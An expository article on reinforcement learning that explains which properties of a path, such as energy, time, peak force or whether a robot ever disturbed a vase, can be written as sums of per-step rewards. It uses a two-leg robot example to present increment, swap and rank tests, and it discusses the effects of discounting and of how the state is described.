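# Which properties of a path can be written as sums of per-step rewards, and which need memory

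## Paths, per-step rewards and a two-leg example

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a game-playing program learns by acting. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the usual examples: −1 for every step a robot spends in a maze, +1 for every empty can it collects, +1 for a won game of chess and −1 for a lost one. The chapter also states the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total reward.

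But designers often care about properties of a whole run, such as how much energy the robot used, whether it ever disturbed anything, and how hard its hardest push was. Total energy is the sum of the energy used at each step, but it is much less obvious that the other two properties can be written as sums. This matters in practice because most of the standard algorithms accept only rewards that depend on one step at a time.

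A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position in a building. An *action* is what the agent does in a state. A *transition* is one step, consisting of a state, an action, and the next state. A *path*, also called a trajectory or a history, is the ordered sequence of states and actions in one run. A *path property* is any rule that assigns a number to each whole path, such as total energy, or 1 if the robot ever touched a vase and 0 otherwise.

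A *per-step reward* is a number that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Papers usually call it a Markov reward, and sometimes a memoryless reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) likewise defines rewards as functions of the state, of the state and action, or of the state, action and next state, but not of history.

The field's standard model, the *Markov decision process*, combines these pieces. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) builds it from six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each transition, a distribution over starting states, a per-step reward, and a discount (explained below). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and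 Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A state can meet that requirement and still lack information a designer needs to score the run. For example, a robot's position and battery charge may determine where it can go next but not show whether it touched something ten minutes ago.

The *return* of a path is the sum of its per-step rewards, with a weight on each:

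$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the per-step reward, and $\gamma$ is the *discount*, a factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Its main mathematical use is to keep the sum finite on paths that never end, where a plain sum could be infinite. A discounted reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Paths that end don't need a discount, so $\gamma$ can be 1. Sutton and Barto fit these paths into the same formula by letting the final state lead only to itself, with reward zero.

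A *policy* is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. It is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. "At the doorway, take the detour" is memoryless, but "At the doorway, take the detour unless you have already touched something" is not, unless the state records whether the agent has touched something.

### Two legs and a doorway

A robot crosses a building in two legs that meet at a doorway. On each leg it can take a near route, which uses 2 joules and brushes a vase, or a detour, which uses 5 joules and touches nothing. The peak force is 8 newtons (N) on the near route of the first leg, 6 N on the near route of the second, and 1 N on either detour. The model is deterministic, with three states (start, doorway, end) and two actions. Each leg counts as one step, so there are four possible paths.

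| First leg | Second leg | Energy (J) | Ever disturbed | Peak force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | near | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| near | detour | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| detour | near | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| detour | detour | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. In the two-leg example the robot only brushes the vase, because a broken vase would lie on the floor for the rest of the run, and a state that described the floor would show what had happened. A brushed vase looks the same as it did before, so when the robot stands in the doorway, the state is just "doorway", whichever route the robot took.

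A designer wants to keep all three numbers in the table low, while algorithms by convention maximise. Flipping the sign of every per-step number flips the sign of every total, so the convention doesn't affect whether a property is a sum, and the numbers in the table can stay positive.

Discounting makes the sum depend on the order of the legs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, near-then-detour comes to 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, and detour-then-near to 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8, although the robot uses 7 joules on both. A discounted sum gives less weight to later steps, but a joule drains the battery by the same amount whenever it is used. A property like energy should therefore be compared with the undiscounted sum.

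### Why algorithms favour per-step rewards

The *value* of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards. The Bellman recursion, which takes its name from Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming in the 1950s, ties the values of neighbouring states together. In words: the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state in which that step ends. As a formula, for a policy $\pi$ that picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, and transition probabilities $T$:

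$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

If the robot in the two-leg example tosses a coin to choose each route, and energy is summed without a discount, the end has value 0 and the doorway has value 3.5, the average of 2 and 5. The start has value 7, the average of 2 + 3.5 and 5 + 3.5, which matches the mean of the four energies in the table. Taking the minimum over actions instead of the average gives the energy of the lowest-energy route, which is 2 joules from the doorway and 4 from the start.

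The recursion saves little with two legs, but with twenty there are 1,048,576 paths, and it still needs only one number for each junction, with two routes to compare at each. This works because each junction has a single value, however the path arrived there. An algorithm that has to treat each way of arriving as a separate case loses the saving. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying per-step rewards: rewards that depend on the whole history suffer from the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of cases as histories get longer. Their other reasons are that economics, biology and psychology also tend to treat reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, and that per-step rewards are standard in the field.

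The recursion works because the total from now on is this step's reward plus the total from the next step on, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. One can therefore average over the future first and add the present reward afterwards. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) covers what goes wrong when costs combine by a maximum. On any single path, the peak from now on is still the larger of this step's cost and the peak of the rest, but averaging over the future first can give the wrong expected peak. Suppose the first leg had produced a peak of 4 N (a hypothetical value, not one from the table) and the robot tosses a coin for the second leg, where the force is 6 N or 1 N. The overall peak is then 6 N or 4 N, which averages 5 N. Averaging the second leg first gives 3.5 N, and the larger of 4 N and 3.5 N is 4 N.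 This answer is wrong because averaging first discards the separate outcomes, which are needed to compute the expected peak.

Some other ways of combining rewards also permit a recursion, as sums do. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) derives the Bellman equations from the step-by-step generation and combination of rewards, treats the discounted sum as one case, and extends the method to others, including a discounted maximum and the Sharpe ratio (a measure from finance that divides an average by its variability). Still, as Subramani and colleagues note, most algorithms require a per-step reward, and the most general alternative, an arbitrary function from paths to real numbers, is generally intractable to optimise. A path property is such a function, so a designer who has one in mind has good reason to find out whether it can be written as a sum of per-step rewards.

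### Rewards for behaviour over time

Planning researchers had recognised the difficulty as a problem of its own by 1996. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed that it is usually easy to find a state description that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, but often much harder to find one that supports the right rewards. For example, a designer may want to reward a robot for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last few steps. Two deliveries can then look identical at the moment of delivery but deserve different rewards. Bacchus and colleagues also list responding to a request within a time limit and keeping to a safety constraint.

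Bacchus and colleagues called the general case a decision process with non-Markovian reward. It is a Markov decision process except that the reward at each step depends on the whole path so far. There are infinitely many possible histories, so nobody can list the reward for each one. Instead, they described rewards by formulas in a logic about the past, with operators such as "previously", "once" and "always until now". They assigned each formula a reward, and at every step the agent receives the rewards for all the formulas that are true at that moment. They restricted the logic to the past because an agent should be rewarded for what has actually happened.

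Even a simple goal such as "reach G" is ambiguous in this language. It might mean a reward in every state where G holds, which is an ordinary per-step reward and encourages the agent to stay there. It might also mean a single reward the first time G holds, or a reward in every state after G has held once. The vase example has the same ambiguity. A fixed penalty for every touch applies twice on the near-near path, whereas "ever disturbed" counts that path once. Only a rule with memory of the first touch can omit the second penalty.

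Methods built on the Bellman recursion do not apply directly to such rewards. The obvious alternative is to search over policies that map entire histories to actions, but Bacchus and colleagues expected this to require a great deal of computation. They instead added the relevant part of the past to the state. The same idea is used in the reward machine, a finite automaton which, as *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) puts it, summarises the reward-relevant history. Thirty years later, *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which both the next observation and the reward depend on the entire history.

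### The question

Let $F$ be a path property. Is there a per-step reward $r$ such that

$$F(\text{path}) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

on every possible path? If there is, $F$ is an *additive property*. The sum carries no discount, for the reason that the battery gave. The designer must also fix one $r$ in advance for all paths together. With a fresh $r$ for each path the task would be trivial, since one could put the whole of $F$ on the first step.

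Exact equality is a stricter standard than some papers use. For tasks defined by an ordering of paths, Abel and colleagues count a reward as successful if the returns put the paths in the right order. Assigning 4 to a near route and 10 to a detour would rank the four paths by energy just as well as assigning 2 and 5, but the totals would no longer be in joules. Equality is useful when a designer has to trade one quantity against another, such as deciding how many joules to use to avoid breaking a vase. It is also useful when chance is involved, because if the sum equals $F$ on every path, the expected sum equals the expected $F$ under any policy.

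Whether a property is additive also depends on how the state is described. For example, "ever disturbed" may not be additive if a robot's state is only its position, but it may be additive if the state also includes a counter of touches.

In the two-leg example, with the state as given, a per-step reward consists of four numbers, one for each route on each leg, and a path's total is the sum of the two numbers for the routes it takes. A column of the table can be written as a sum of per-step rewards if some choice of the four numbers gives the right total for every path. For energy, 2 for the near route and 5 for the detour on each leg works. No four numbers work for "ever disturbed" or for peak force.

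## Two tests for whether a property adds up

In a model with four paths, a designer can show by hand that no four numbers reproduce the "ever disturbed" column. For a larger model, the designer needs tests that use only a few paths at a time. The increment test applies when the property also has a value partway through a run, as a running energy total does. The swap test requires only the scores of finished runs.

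### The increment test

Let $f(h)$ be the value of the property on an unfinished path $h$, and let $h \cdot e$ be the same path with one more step $e$ appended. The *increment* is the change that the step brings:

$$f(h \cdot e) - f(h)$$

A property that starts at zero is additive exactly when this difference depends only on $e$. That is, whenever two paths reach the same state and then take the same step, that step must change the property by the same amount on both.

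One direction is immediate. If $f$ is a sum of per-step rewards, appending $e$ adds $r(e)$ and leaves the earlier terms alone, so the increment is $r(e)$ whatever came before. For the other direction, suppose the increment of each step is the same after every path, and use it as the reward $r(e)$. On a path of three steps, the rewards add up to

$$[f(e_1) - f(\varnothing)] + [f(e_1 e_2) - f(e_1)] + [f(e_1 e_2 e_3) - f(e_1 e_2)]$$

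where $\varnothing$ is the empty path. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only $f(e_1 e_2 e_3) - f(\varnothing)$ remains. This cancellation is *telescoping*, and it works for any number of steps. It also explains why the property should start at zero, since otherwise the sum is off by the starting value.

Any path property, additive or not, can be written as a telescoping sum of increments, but properties differ in what information is needed to compute each increment. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) define reward as this increment, the change in a history's utility when one more transition is appended, and note that computing it generally requires complete memory of the history. Most properties that designers care about require much less memory. The test is therefore to write out the increment and see which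 quantities appear in it.

For energy, the increment is the energy the step uses, in joules. For time, it is the duration of the step, or 1 if the property counts steps. Neither formula includes information about the past, so both properties are additive as long as the state and action determine the joules and the seconds.

For "ever disturbed", the increment is 1 if the step touches the vase and no earlier step did, and 0 otherwise. In the two-leg example, the near route on the second leg adds 1 after a detour and 0 after another near route. The same step has two different increments, so the property is not additive. The only missing information is whether the robot has already touched the vase.

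To define order precisely, suppose a robot can touch two pads, $x$ and $y$, and let "$x$ before $y$" be 1 if some touch of $x$ comes before some touch of $y$. The increment is 1 when the robot touches $y$, has touched $x$ earlier, and has not already completed such a pair. The reward must therefore depend on whether the robot has touched $x$ and whether the pair is complete.

For a maximum, let $m$ be the peak so far and $c$ the force on the new step. The increment is $\max(0, c - m)$, so the quantity to remember is $m$. For example, a force of 6 N adds nothing after a peak of 8 N but adds 5 N after a peak of 1 N.

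For an average, let $m$ be the mean over the $n$ steps so far. A new step with value $c$ changes the mean by

$$\frac{c - m}{n + 1}$$

A 5-joule step raises the mean by 1.5 joules after one 2-joule step, but by only 0.3 joules after nine 2-joule steps. Computing the reward therefore requires both the current mean and the number of steps so far.

In each failing case, the formula contains the quantities that the designer would have to add to the state. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this by setting the reward to the increment and extending the state with whatever the increment needs. For example, a maximum needs the running maximum, a mean needs the sum and the count, and a product needs the running product. The Sharpe ratio needs the running mean, the running mean of the squares, and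 the count. Reward machines also supply the missing memory, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains.

The definition of reward in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (Hartmanns and Modderman, 2026) already contains the test. The paper studies Markov chains, which have states and transition probabilities but no actions, and adds a reward to each transition. It defines the reward as a function $R$ on whole paths and requires that $R(xsy) = R(xs) + R(sy)$ for every path that passes through a state $s$ and has positive probability. This means that if a path is cut at any state, the values of the two pieces must add up to the value of the whole. Hartmanns and Modderman note that such a function corresponds to exactly one number per transition. Cutting off only the last step gives the increment test.

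The result of the increment test can depend on how the designer scores unfinished paths. Suppose an energy meter shows 0 until the run ends and then shows the total. The increment of the last step depends on everything before it, although total energy is still additive. Similarly, if every run lasts exactly ten steps, the average on a finished run is the total divided by ten, and a reward of $c/10$ per step produces it. Scoring unfinished paths by their running mean fails the test, but scoring them by the total so far divided by ten passes. So a pass proves that the finished scores are additive, but a failure may only mean that the designer chose the wrong values for unfinished paths.

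### The swap test

Take two finished paths that are in the same state at the same time. Cut both of them there and exchange their second halves. The two new paths contain the same steps as the two old ones, at the same times. If the property is a sum of per-step rewards, the two scores must therefore have the same total before and after the exchange. With $p$ and $p'$ for the first halves and $q$ and $q'$ for the second halves, the condition is:

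$$F(pq) + F(p'q') = F(pq') + F(p'q)$$

In the two-leg example, the near-near and detour-detour paths meet in the doorway, so exchanging their second legs gives near-detour and detour-near. If a property is a sum of per-step rewards, its total over the original two paths must equal its total over the new two. The totals agree for energy, since 4 + 10 = 7 + 7. They differ for "ever disturbed" (1 + 0 and 1 + 1) and for peak force (8 + 1 and 8 + 6), so no per-step reward can produce either of these properties.

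To test order, we can have each leg touch one pad instead of offering two routes. The paths $xy$ and $yx$ meet in the doorway, and exchanging their second legs gives $xx$ and $yy$. Only $xy$ has a touch of $x$ followed by a touch of $y$, so the sum is 1 + 0 for the original paths and 0 + 0 for the new ones, and the property fails the test. The similar property "the first pad touched was $x$" passes. It is 1 on $xy$ and $xx$ and 0 on the other two paths, so both sums are 1, and a reward of 1 for touching $x$ on the first leg produces it exactly.

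Average energy per step also fails when paths vary in length. Suppose one path takes one step of 2 joules to reach a junction and another step of 2 joules to finish. A second path takes one step of 5 joules to reach the same junction, then finishes in two steps of 2 and 5 joules. Their averages are 2 and 4, which add up to 6. After the paths exchange endings, the averages are 3 (for 2, 2 and 5) and 3.5 (for 5 and 2), which add up to 6.5. The total energy is 16 joules before and after the exchange, but the number of steps each path's energy is divided by changes.

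*Markov chain Monte Carlo test of toric homogeneous Markov chains* (Takemura and Hara, 2010) uses the same operation, under the name "crossing path swapping", to test whether observed sequences could come from a Markov chain whose transition probabilities stay constant over time. In the paper's models, the probability of a path is a product with one factor for each transition, apart from terms for the starting state and normalisation. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the algebra is the same as for per-step rewards.

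A single failed swap, which involves only four paths, shows that the property does not add up. Passing one swap proves little, because the property may fail at another state or with another pair of paths.

### Why passing every swap is enough

If a property passes every possible swap, it can be written as a sum of per-step rewards, provided that each reward may also depend on when in the run its transition happens (a *time stamp*). The proof assumes that runs are finite and that what can follow a state at a given time doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The second assumption holds in any Markov decision process, because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

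For each state $s$ and time $t$, choose one default ending $q^*_{s,t}$, meaning some way of finishing the run from there. At a final state, the default ending is empty. Now take any other ending $q$ and any two first halves $p$ and $p'$ that reach $s$ at time $t$. Writing $q^*$ for the default ending there, the swap condition rearranges to

$$F(pq) - F(pq^*) = F(p'q) - F(p'q^*)$$

So replacing the default ending with $q$ changes the score by the same amount, $B_{s,t}(q)$, whatever the first half is. Then $F(pq) = F(pq^*) + B_{s,t}(q)$, which splits the score into a part that depends on the first half and a part that depends on the second.

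The next move is to give the property values on unfinished paths. Let $f(h)$ be the score of $h$ completed with the default ending from wherever it has arrived. Suppose $h$ has reached $s$ at time $t$, and the next step $e$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Without the step, the run ends with $q^*_{s,t}$. With it, the run ends with $e$ followed by $q^*_{s',t+1}$. Both are endings of the same first half $h$, so the difference is

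$$f(h \cdot e) - f(h) = B_{s,t}\big(e\, q^*_{s',t+1}\big)$$

The right-hand side depends on the step and the time but not on $h$, so it is the one number for the transition. We isolated it by comparing the splits at two neighbouring states. Summed along the path, these numbers telescope to $f$ on the whole path minus $f$ on the empty path. A whole path has nothing left to complete, so $f$ there equals $F$. On the empty path, $f$ is the score of the default run from the starting state. This score is a constant, so the designer can add it to the reward for the first step, and the rewards then sum to $F$.

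The construction also shows how to compute the rewards. In the two-leg energy example, if the default is the detour on both legs, the default run scores 10, and each near route lowers the score by 3. Adding the constant 10 to the first leg's rewards gives 7 for near and 10 for detour on that leg, and −3 and 0 on the second. The four totals are correct at 4, 7, 7 and 10, but the individual rewards are not the joules used on each leg. Scores of finished runs determine only the totals, so subtracting 5 from both rewards on the first leg and adding 5 to both on the second changes no score. This recovers the actual joules, 2 and 5 on each leg. If a property has known values on unfinished paths, the rewards are fixed, because each must equal the change in the property's value at that step.

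Takemura and Hara's results lead to the same conclusion in a different way. They cite a theorem for the case where every sequence of states is possible. If two collections of paths contain each transition equally often at each time, a series of crossing path swappings can turn one collection into the other. A property whose total is unchanged by every swap therefore has the same total on both collections, so it depends only on the time-stamped transitions.

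### Rewards without time stamps

A per-step reward, as defined earlier, can depend on time only if the state includes a clock. This makes no difference in the two-leg example, because the robot can be in the doorway at only one time, but it matters in other models. Takemura and Hara give an example with two states, 1 and 2, and the paths 1121 and 1211. Both paths contain the transitions 1→1, 1→2 and 2→1 once each, so any reward without a time stamp gives them the same total. But the property "in state 2 after one step" is 0 on 1121 and 1 on 1211, so it is not additive. It still passes every same-time swap, because a reward of 1 for entering state 2 on the first step produces it. Similarly, a reward that shrinks with time produces discounted energy, but an undiscounted sum without time stamps cannot if the same step can happen early or late.

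Without time stamps, the order of the steps drops out, and only the number of times each transition occurs is left. If $N_e$ is the number of times transition $e$ occurs on a path, the property must have the form

$$F(\text{path}) = \sum_e N_e(\text{path})\, r(e)$$

This is linear in the transition counts, so ordinary linear algebra can settle whether a suitable $r$ exists. Make a matrix $A$ with one row for each possible path and one column for each transition, and enter the counts. For the two-leg example it is:

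| Path | Near, leg 1 | Detour, leg 1 | Near, leg 2 | Detour, leg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near, near | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| near, detour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| detour, near | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| detour, detour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The next step is to append the scores as an extra column. The property is additive exactly when this column does not raise the matrix's rank (the number of linearly independent rows or columns). Without the extra column, this table has rank 3, because the top and bottom rows have the same sum as the middle two. The energy scores 4, 7, 7 and 10 satisfy the same relation (4 + 10 = 7 + 7), so the rank stays at 3. The columns for "ever disturbed" and for peak force do not satisfy it, so each raises the rank to 4.

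The only relation among these rows is the one the swap test uses, so the two checks agree here. Other paths can give other relations, such as the identical rows for 1121 and 1211, and the rank check covers all of them. Takemura and Hara use the same counts, with paths as columns and extra rows for the starting state. *A Markov basis for two-state toric homogeneous Markov chain model* (2010) leaves out those rows, so its matrix matches the one here.

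Listing all the exchanges that one would need instead of the rank check is surprisingly hard. For two states and sequences of four or more, Takemura and Hara prove that four kinds suffice:

- crossing path swappings
- replacing one path with another that has identical counts
- exchanging pairs of transitions between two different times
- one further family of moves

They also solve the case of three time points with any number of states, but leave the general case as a conjecture. But their problem is harder than a designer's, because they need to get from one set of observed paths to another without the count of any path going negative. The rank check has no such restriction.

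This test's main drawback is the size of its matrix, which has 1,048,576 rows for twenty legs with two routes each. But the matrix has only 40 columns and its rank is 21, so an additive property's values on 21 well-chosen paths determine its values on all the others. One such choice is the path with a detour on every leg and the twenty paths that take exactly one near route. For "ever disturbed", the all-detour path scores 0 and each of the twenty scores 1. An additive property with those scores would score 2 on a path with two near routes, but "ever disturbed" scores 1, and this single mismatch rules out additivity. To prove additivity, the designer has to check every row or find an argument that covers them all, such as the increment test.

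As a shortcut, one can also swap the endings of paths that pass through the same state at different times, provided that a run can last any number of steps and the possible continuations from a state do not depend on the time. A property that passes all these swaps is additive without time stamps. The proof is the same as before, but with one default ending for each state instead of one for each state and time. Because the agent may return to the starting state, the designer adds that state's constant to every step that leaves it and subtracts the constant from every step that returns, so the constant counts once in total.

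### The verdict depends on the state and the possible paths

| Property | Increment from one more step | What else the reward must know | Sums before and after a swap | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | joules used on the step | nothing | 4 + 10 = 7 + 7 | yes |
| Time, in steps | 1 | nothing | 2 + 2 = 2 + 2 | yes |
| Ever disturbed | 1 on the first touch, then 0 | whether there was an earlier touch | 1 + 0 ≠ 1 + 1 | no |
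| $x$ before $y$ | 1 on the first $y$ after an $x$ | whether $x$ has occurred, and whether the pair is complete | 1 + 0 ≠ 0 + 0 | no |
| Peak force | amount above the peak so far | the peak so far | 8 + 1 ≠ 8 + 6 | no |
| Average, varying length | $(c - m)/(n + 1)$ | mean so far and number of steps | 2 + 4 ≠ 3 + 3.5 | no |

Each "no" holds only for a particular description of the state. Suppose the designer splits the doorway into two states, "doorway, nothing touched" and "doorway, something touched". Near-near and detour-detour no longer pass through the same doorway state, so the swap that ruled out "ever disturbed" is impossible. A reward of 1 for taking a near route from the start or from "doorway, nothing touched", and 0 for every other step, now gives the right total on all four paths.

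In the extreme case, each state identifies the whole path that led to it. The state then contains everything an increment could depend on, so every path property is additive. A program that writes text one word at a time, with all the text so far as its state, satisfies this condition. A sum of per-step rewards can therefore match any property of the finished text, such as its length, the quality of its worst sentence or the order of two arguments. But we learn little about the property itself from this, and we lose the saving that per-step rewards were supposed to bring, because no two paths share a state.

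Whether a property is additive also depends on which paths are possible. Suppose each pad locks after one touch, so that only $xy$ and $yx$ can occur. Order is now additive, because the paths that made it fail, $xx$ and $yy$, are ruled out. A reward of 1 for touching $x$ on the first leg, and 0 for everything else, gives 1 on $xy$ and 0 on $yx$. In the matrix, the two remaining rows are independent, so every property of these two paths is additive. The reward has to depend on the full transition, including the state where the step begins, because a reward based only on the pad touched would give $xy$ and $yx$ the same total.

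Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that older theorems about additive utility assume a product space of outcomes, where any choice for one component can go with any choice for the others. Paths don't satisfy this assumption because each transition has to start where the last one ended, so the paper needs stronger axioms than the older theorems do. Its running example has the same shape as the two-leg building, with two routes into a shared state and two routes out.

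Restrictions on the possible paths can also make the swap test useless. Suppose there are three pads, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and only six paths can occur: $xx$, $xy$, $yy$, $yz$, $zz$ and $zx$. Exchanging the second legs of $xx$ and $yy$ gives $xy$, which is possible, and $yx$, which is not. Every pair of paths that differ on both legs has the same problem, so there is no swap to carry out. The property "same pad twice" is still not additive, because $xx$, $yy$ and $zz$ together contain the same steps as $xy$, $yz$ and $zx$, but the first three scores add up to 3 and the other three to 0. The rank check detects this relation. Such cases arise when something outside the state description limits what the agent can do next, which breaks the assumption behind the proof that passing every swap is enough.

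### A condition based on matching a policy

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, give a condition of a different kind. They study maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for random behaviour to the usual return. Such an agent aims to produce each path with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. For a reward $R(\tau)$ on whole paths $\tau$ of exactly $T$ steps, with no discount, the target distribution is

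$$p_R(\tau) \propto p_1(s_1)\, e^{R(\tau)} \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p_1$ is the distribution over starting states, and the product contains the environment's transition probabilities. Their lemma assumes that some memoryless policy $\pi$ produces exactly this distribution over paths. If so, $R$ is a sum of rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

The proof sets the two distributions equal to each other. Under the policy, the probability of a path is the same product with $\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ in place of $e^{R(\tau)}$. The starting and transition probabilities cancel, which leaves $e^{R(\tau)} = c' \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ for some constant $c'$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and spreading the constant evenly over the steps gives the reward:

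$$r(s, a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \frac{1}{T} \log c'$$

In the two-leg example, let $R$ be minus the energy. The four paths then have weights $e^{-4}$, $e^{-7}$, $e^{-7}$ and $e^{-10}$. A robot that independently takes the near route on each leg with probability $1/(1 + e^{-3})$, about 0.95, produces the paths in exactly these proportions, so the lemma applies. Now let $R$ be minus "ever disturbed". The weights are $e^{-1}$ for the three paths that touch the vase and 1 for the path that does not. To match these weights, the robot would have to detour on the second leg with probability 0.5 if it took the near route on the first leg, and about 0.73 if it detoured. A memoryless policy has only one probability for each action in the doorway, so it cannot do this.

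In the main text, Eysenbach and Levine cite the lemma without its assumption and write that a path-level reward can "always" be decomposed in this way. The result they are proving there also assumes a matching policy, so their argument is sound. But the claim is false in general, and order and peak force are counterexamples.

The condition is also stricter than additivity when transitions are random. Suppose a run has two steps and the agent has only one action available at each. The first step leads to a left or a right room with equal probability. The second step earns 0 in the left room and 1 in the right. The total reward is a sum of per-step rewards. But the target distribution puts the agent in the right room with probability $e/(1 + e)$, about 0.73, while every policy gets there with probability 0.5, so no policy matches the target. A property can therefore have no matching policy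 and still not need memory, and a designer who finds no match has to go back to the swap test or the rank check.

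## Energy, contact force and time: the conditions under which sums are exact

Energy and time pass both the increment test and the swap test. But in the two-leg example, each route used a fixed number of joules and the rewards were summed without a discount. Robots and the algorithms that train them often break one of these conditions, and then the per-step rewards don't add up to the energy or time used.

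### What a discount does to a total

Suppose a robot uses 1 joule on each of 100 steps. The true total is 100 joules, but with a discount of 0.99 the sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{99} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 63.4$$

The last step has a weight of $0.99^{99}$, about 0.37. Rescaling cannot correct the discounted total, because the error depends on when the robot uses the energy. A robot that waits for 50 steps and then uses 2.2 joules per step for the next 50 uses 110 joules, but its discounted total is 52.6. An agent trained on the discounted sum would choose this plan, although it drains the battery more.

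Discounts of this size are common. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) compares two learning algorithms on walking robots, using steps of 0.02 seconds and discounts of 0.99 for one algorithm and 0.97 for the other. At that step length, the 100 steps last two seconds, and a discount of 0.97 reduces the total from 100 joules to 31.7. The effect also depends on step length, since a discount of 0.99 per step leaves a weight of 0.61 after one second with 0.02-second steps, but 0.37 with 0.01-second steps.

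Time has the same problem. With a penalty of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, the total penalty is 63.4 for a run of 100 steps and 86.6 for a run of 200, so doubling the time adds only 37%. The agent still ranks runs of known length correctly, because longer runs have larger penalties, but it can go wrong when the length is uncertain. A coin toss between 10 and 200 steps takes 105 steps on average, but its expected discounted penalty is 48.1, so the agent would choose it over a guaranteed 100 steps.

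Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a chance that the run ends can act as a discount. The discounted total is right in this one case. Here, 63.4 joules is the expected energy use of a robot that has a 1% chance of stopping for good after each step. If the designer expects no such failures, the figure is too low.

A designer who has to train with a discount of 0.99 can cancel it by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $1/0.99^t$. The reward then depends on the time, so the state must include a clock. The multiplier is about 2.7 after 100 steps but exceeds 20,000 after 1,000, so this is practical only for short runs.

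### The state must determine the joules

The mechanical power at a joint is its torque (turning force) multiplied by its velocity. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026) compute this product for the 12 joints of a four-legged robot and add up the absolute values over 25 steps of 0.02 seconds. Multiplying this sum by 0.02 would give the energy in joules.

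A state that lists only joint positions is not enough for this sum. *TactileStep* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot to land softly. The action is a target position for each joint, and a controller computes the torque from the distance to the target, minus a damping term that grows with the joint's velocity. Suppose the distance term is 15 newton-metres (N·m) and the damping is 1 N·m for each radian per second. With the same position and action, a joint at rest gets 15 N·m and delivers no power, while a joint turning at 5 radians per second gets 10 N·m and delivers 50 watts, or 1 joule over 0.02 seconds. If the reward also used the next position, the velocity could be estimated from the distance moved, but a foot hitting the ground can change the velocity abruptly within the step.

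Issa and colleagues' robot has two controllers, and only the fast one has joint velocities in its state. The slow one chooses a gait every half second from six numbers that describe the body's average motion and its tilt. Issa and colleagues acknowledge that these six numbers are not enough to estimate energy-related signals accurately, so they also give the gait parameters to the critic, the network that estimates values during training. The slow controller's reward also penalizes changes in gait, so it depends on the previous gait as well as the current one. Such penalties are common. *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, from the widely used robot simulation framework Isaac Lab, includes a penalty on the difference between the current action and the last one. *Bridging the Gap* uses the same penalty and includes the previous action in the agent's inputs, which provides the one step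 of memory the penalty needs.

Many "energy" penalties sum squared torque instead of energy. Isaac Lab, *Bridging the Gap* and *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains legged robots to tolerate faults, all do this. The documentation of mjlab, another robot-learning framework, describes its version as a penalty on energy-intensive actions. The choice has a physical basis, since heat losses in an electric motor grow roughly with the square of the torque. But a joint can deliver the same 20 watts with 10 N·m at 2 radians per second or with 2 N·m at 10 radians per second, and the squared torques are 100 and 4. The sum is exact for squared torque, but it does not measure how many joules the robot used.

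Issa and colleagues divide the half-second total of mechanical power by a weighted speed to get $x$, then use $e^{-x}$ as the reward. Two half-seconds with $x = 1$ each give a summed reward of 0.74, while one with $x = 0$ and one with $x = 2$ give 1.14. Both runs have the same total $x$, so the summed reward doesn't measure total $x$.

### Impulse and peak

"Contact force" can refer to several properties of a path. Suppose a foot sensor reads 3, 8 and 6 N on three steps of 0.1 seconds each. The *impulse*, which is force multiplied by time, is a sum over the steps, (3 + 8 + 6) × 0.1 = 1.7 newton-seconds (N·s). The peak force is 8 N, which is the maximum of the readings and can't be written as a sum over the steps.

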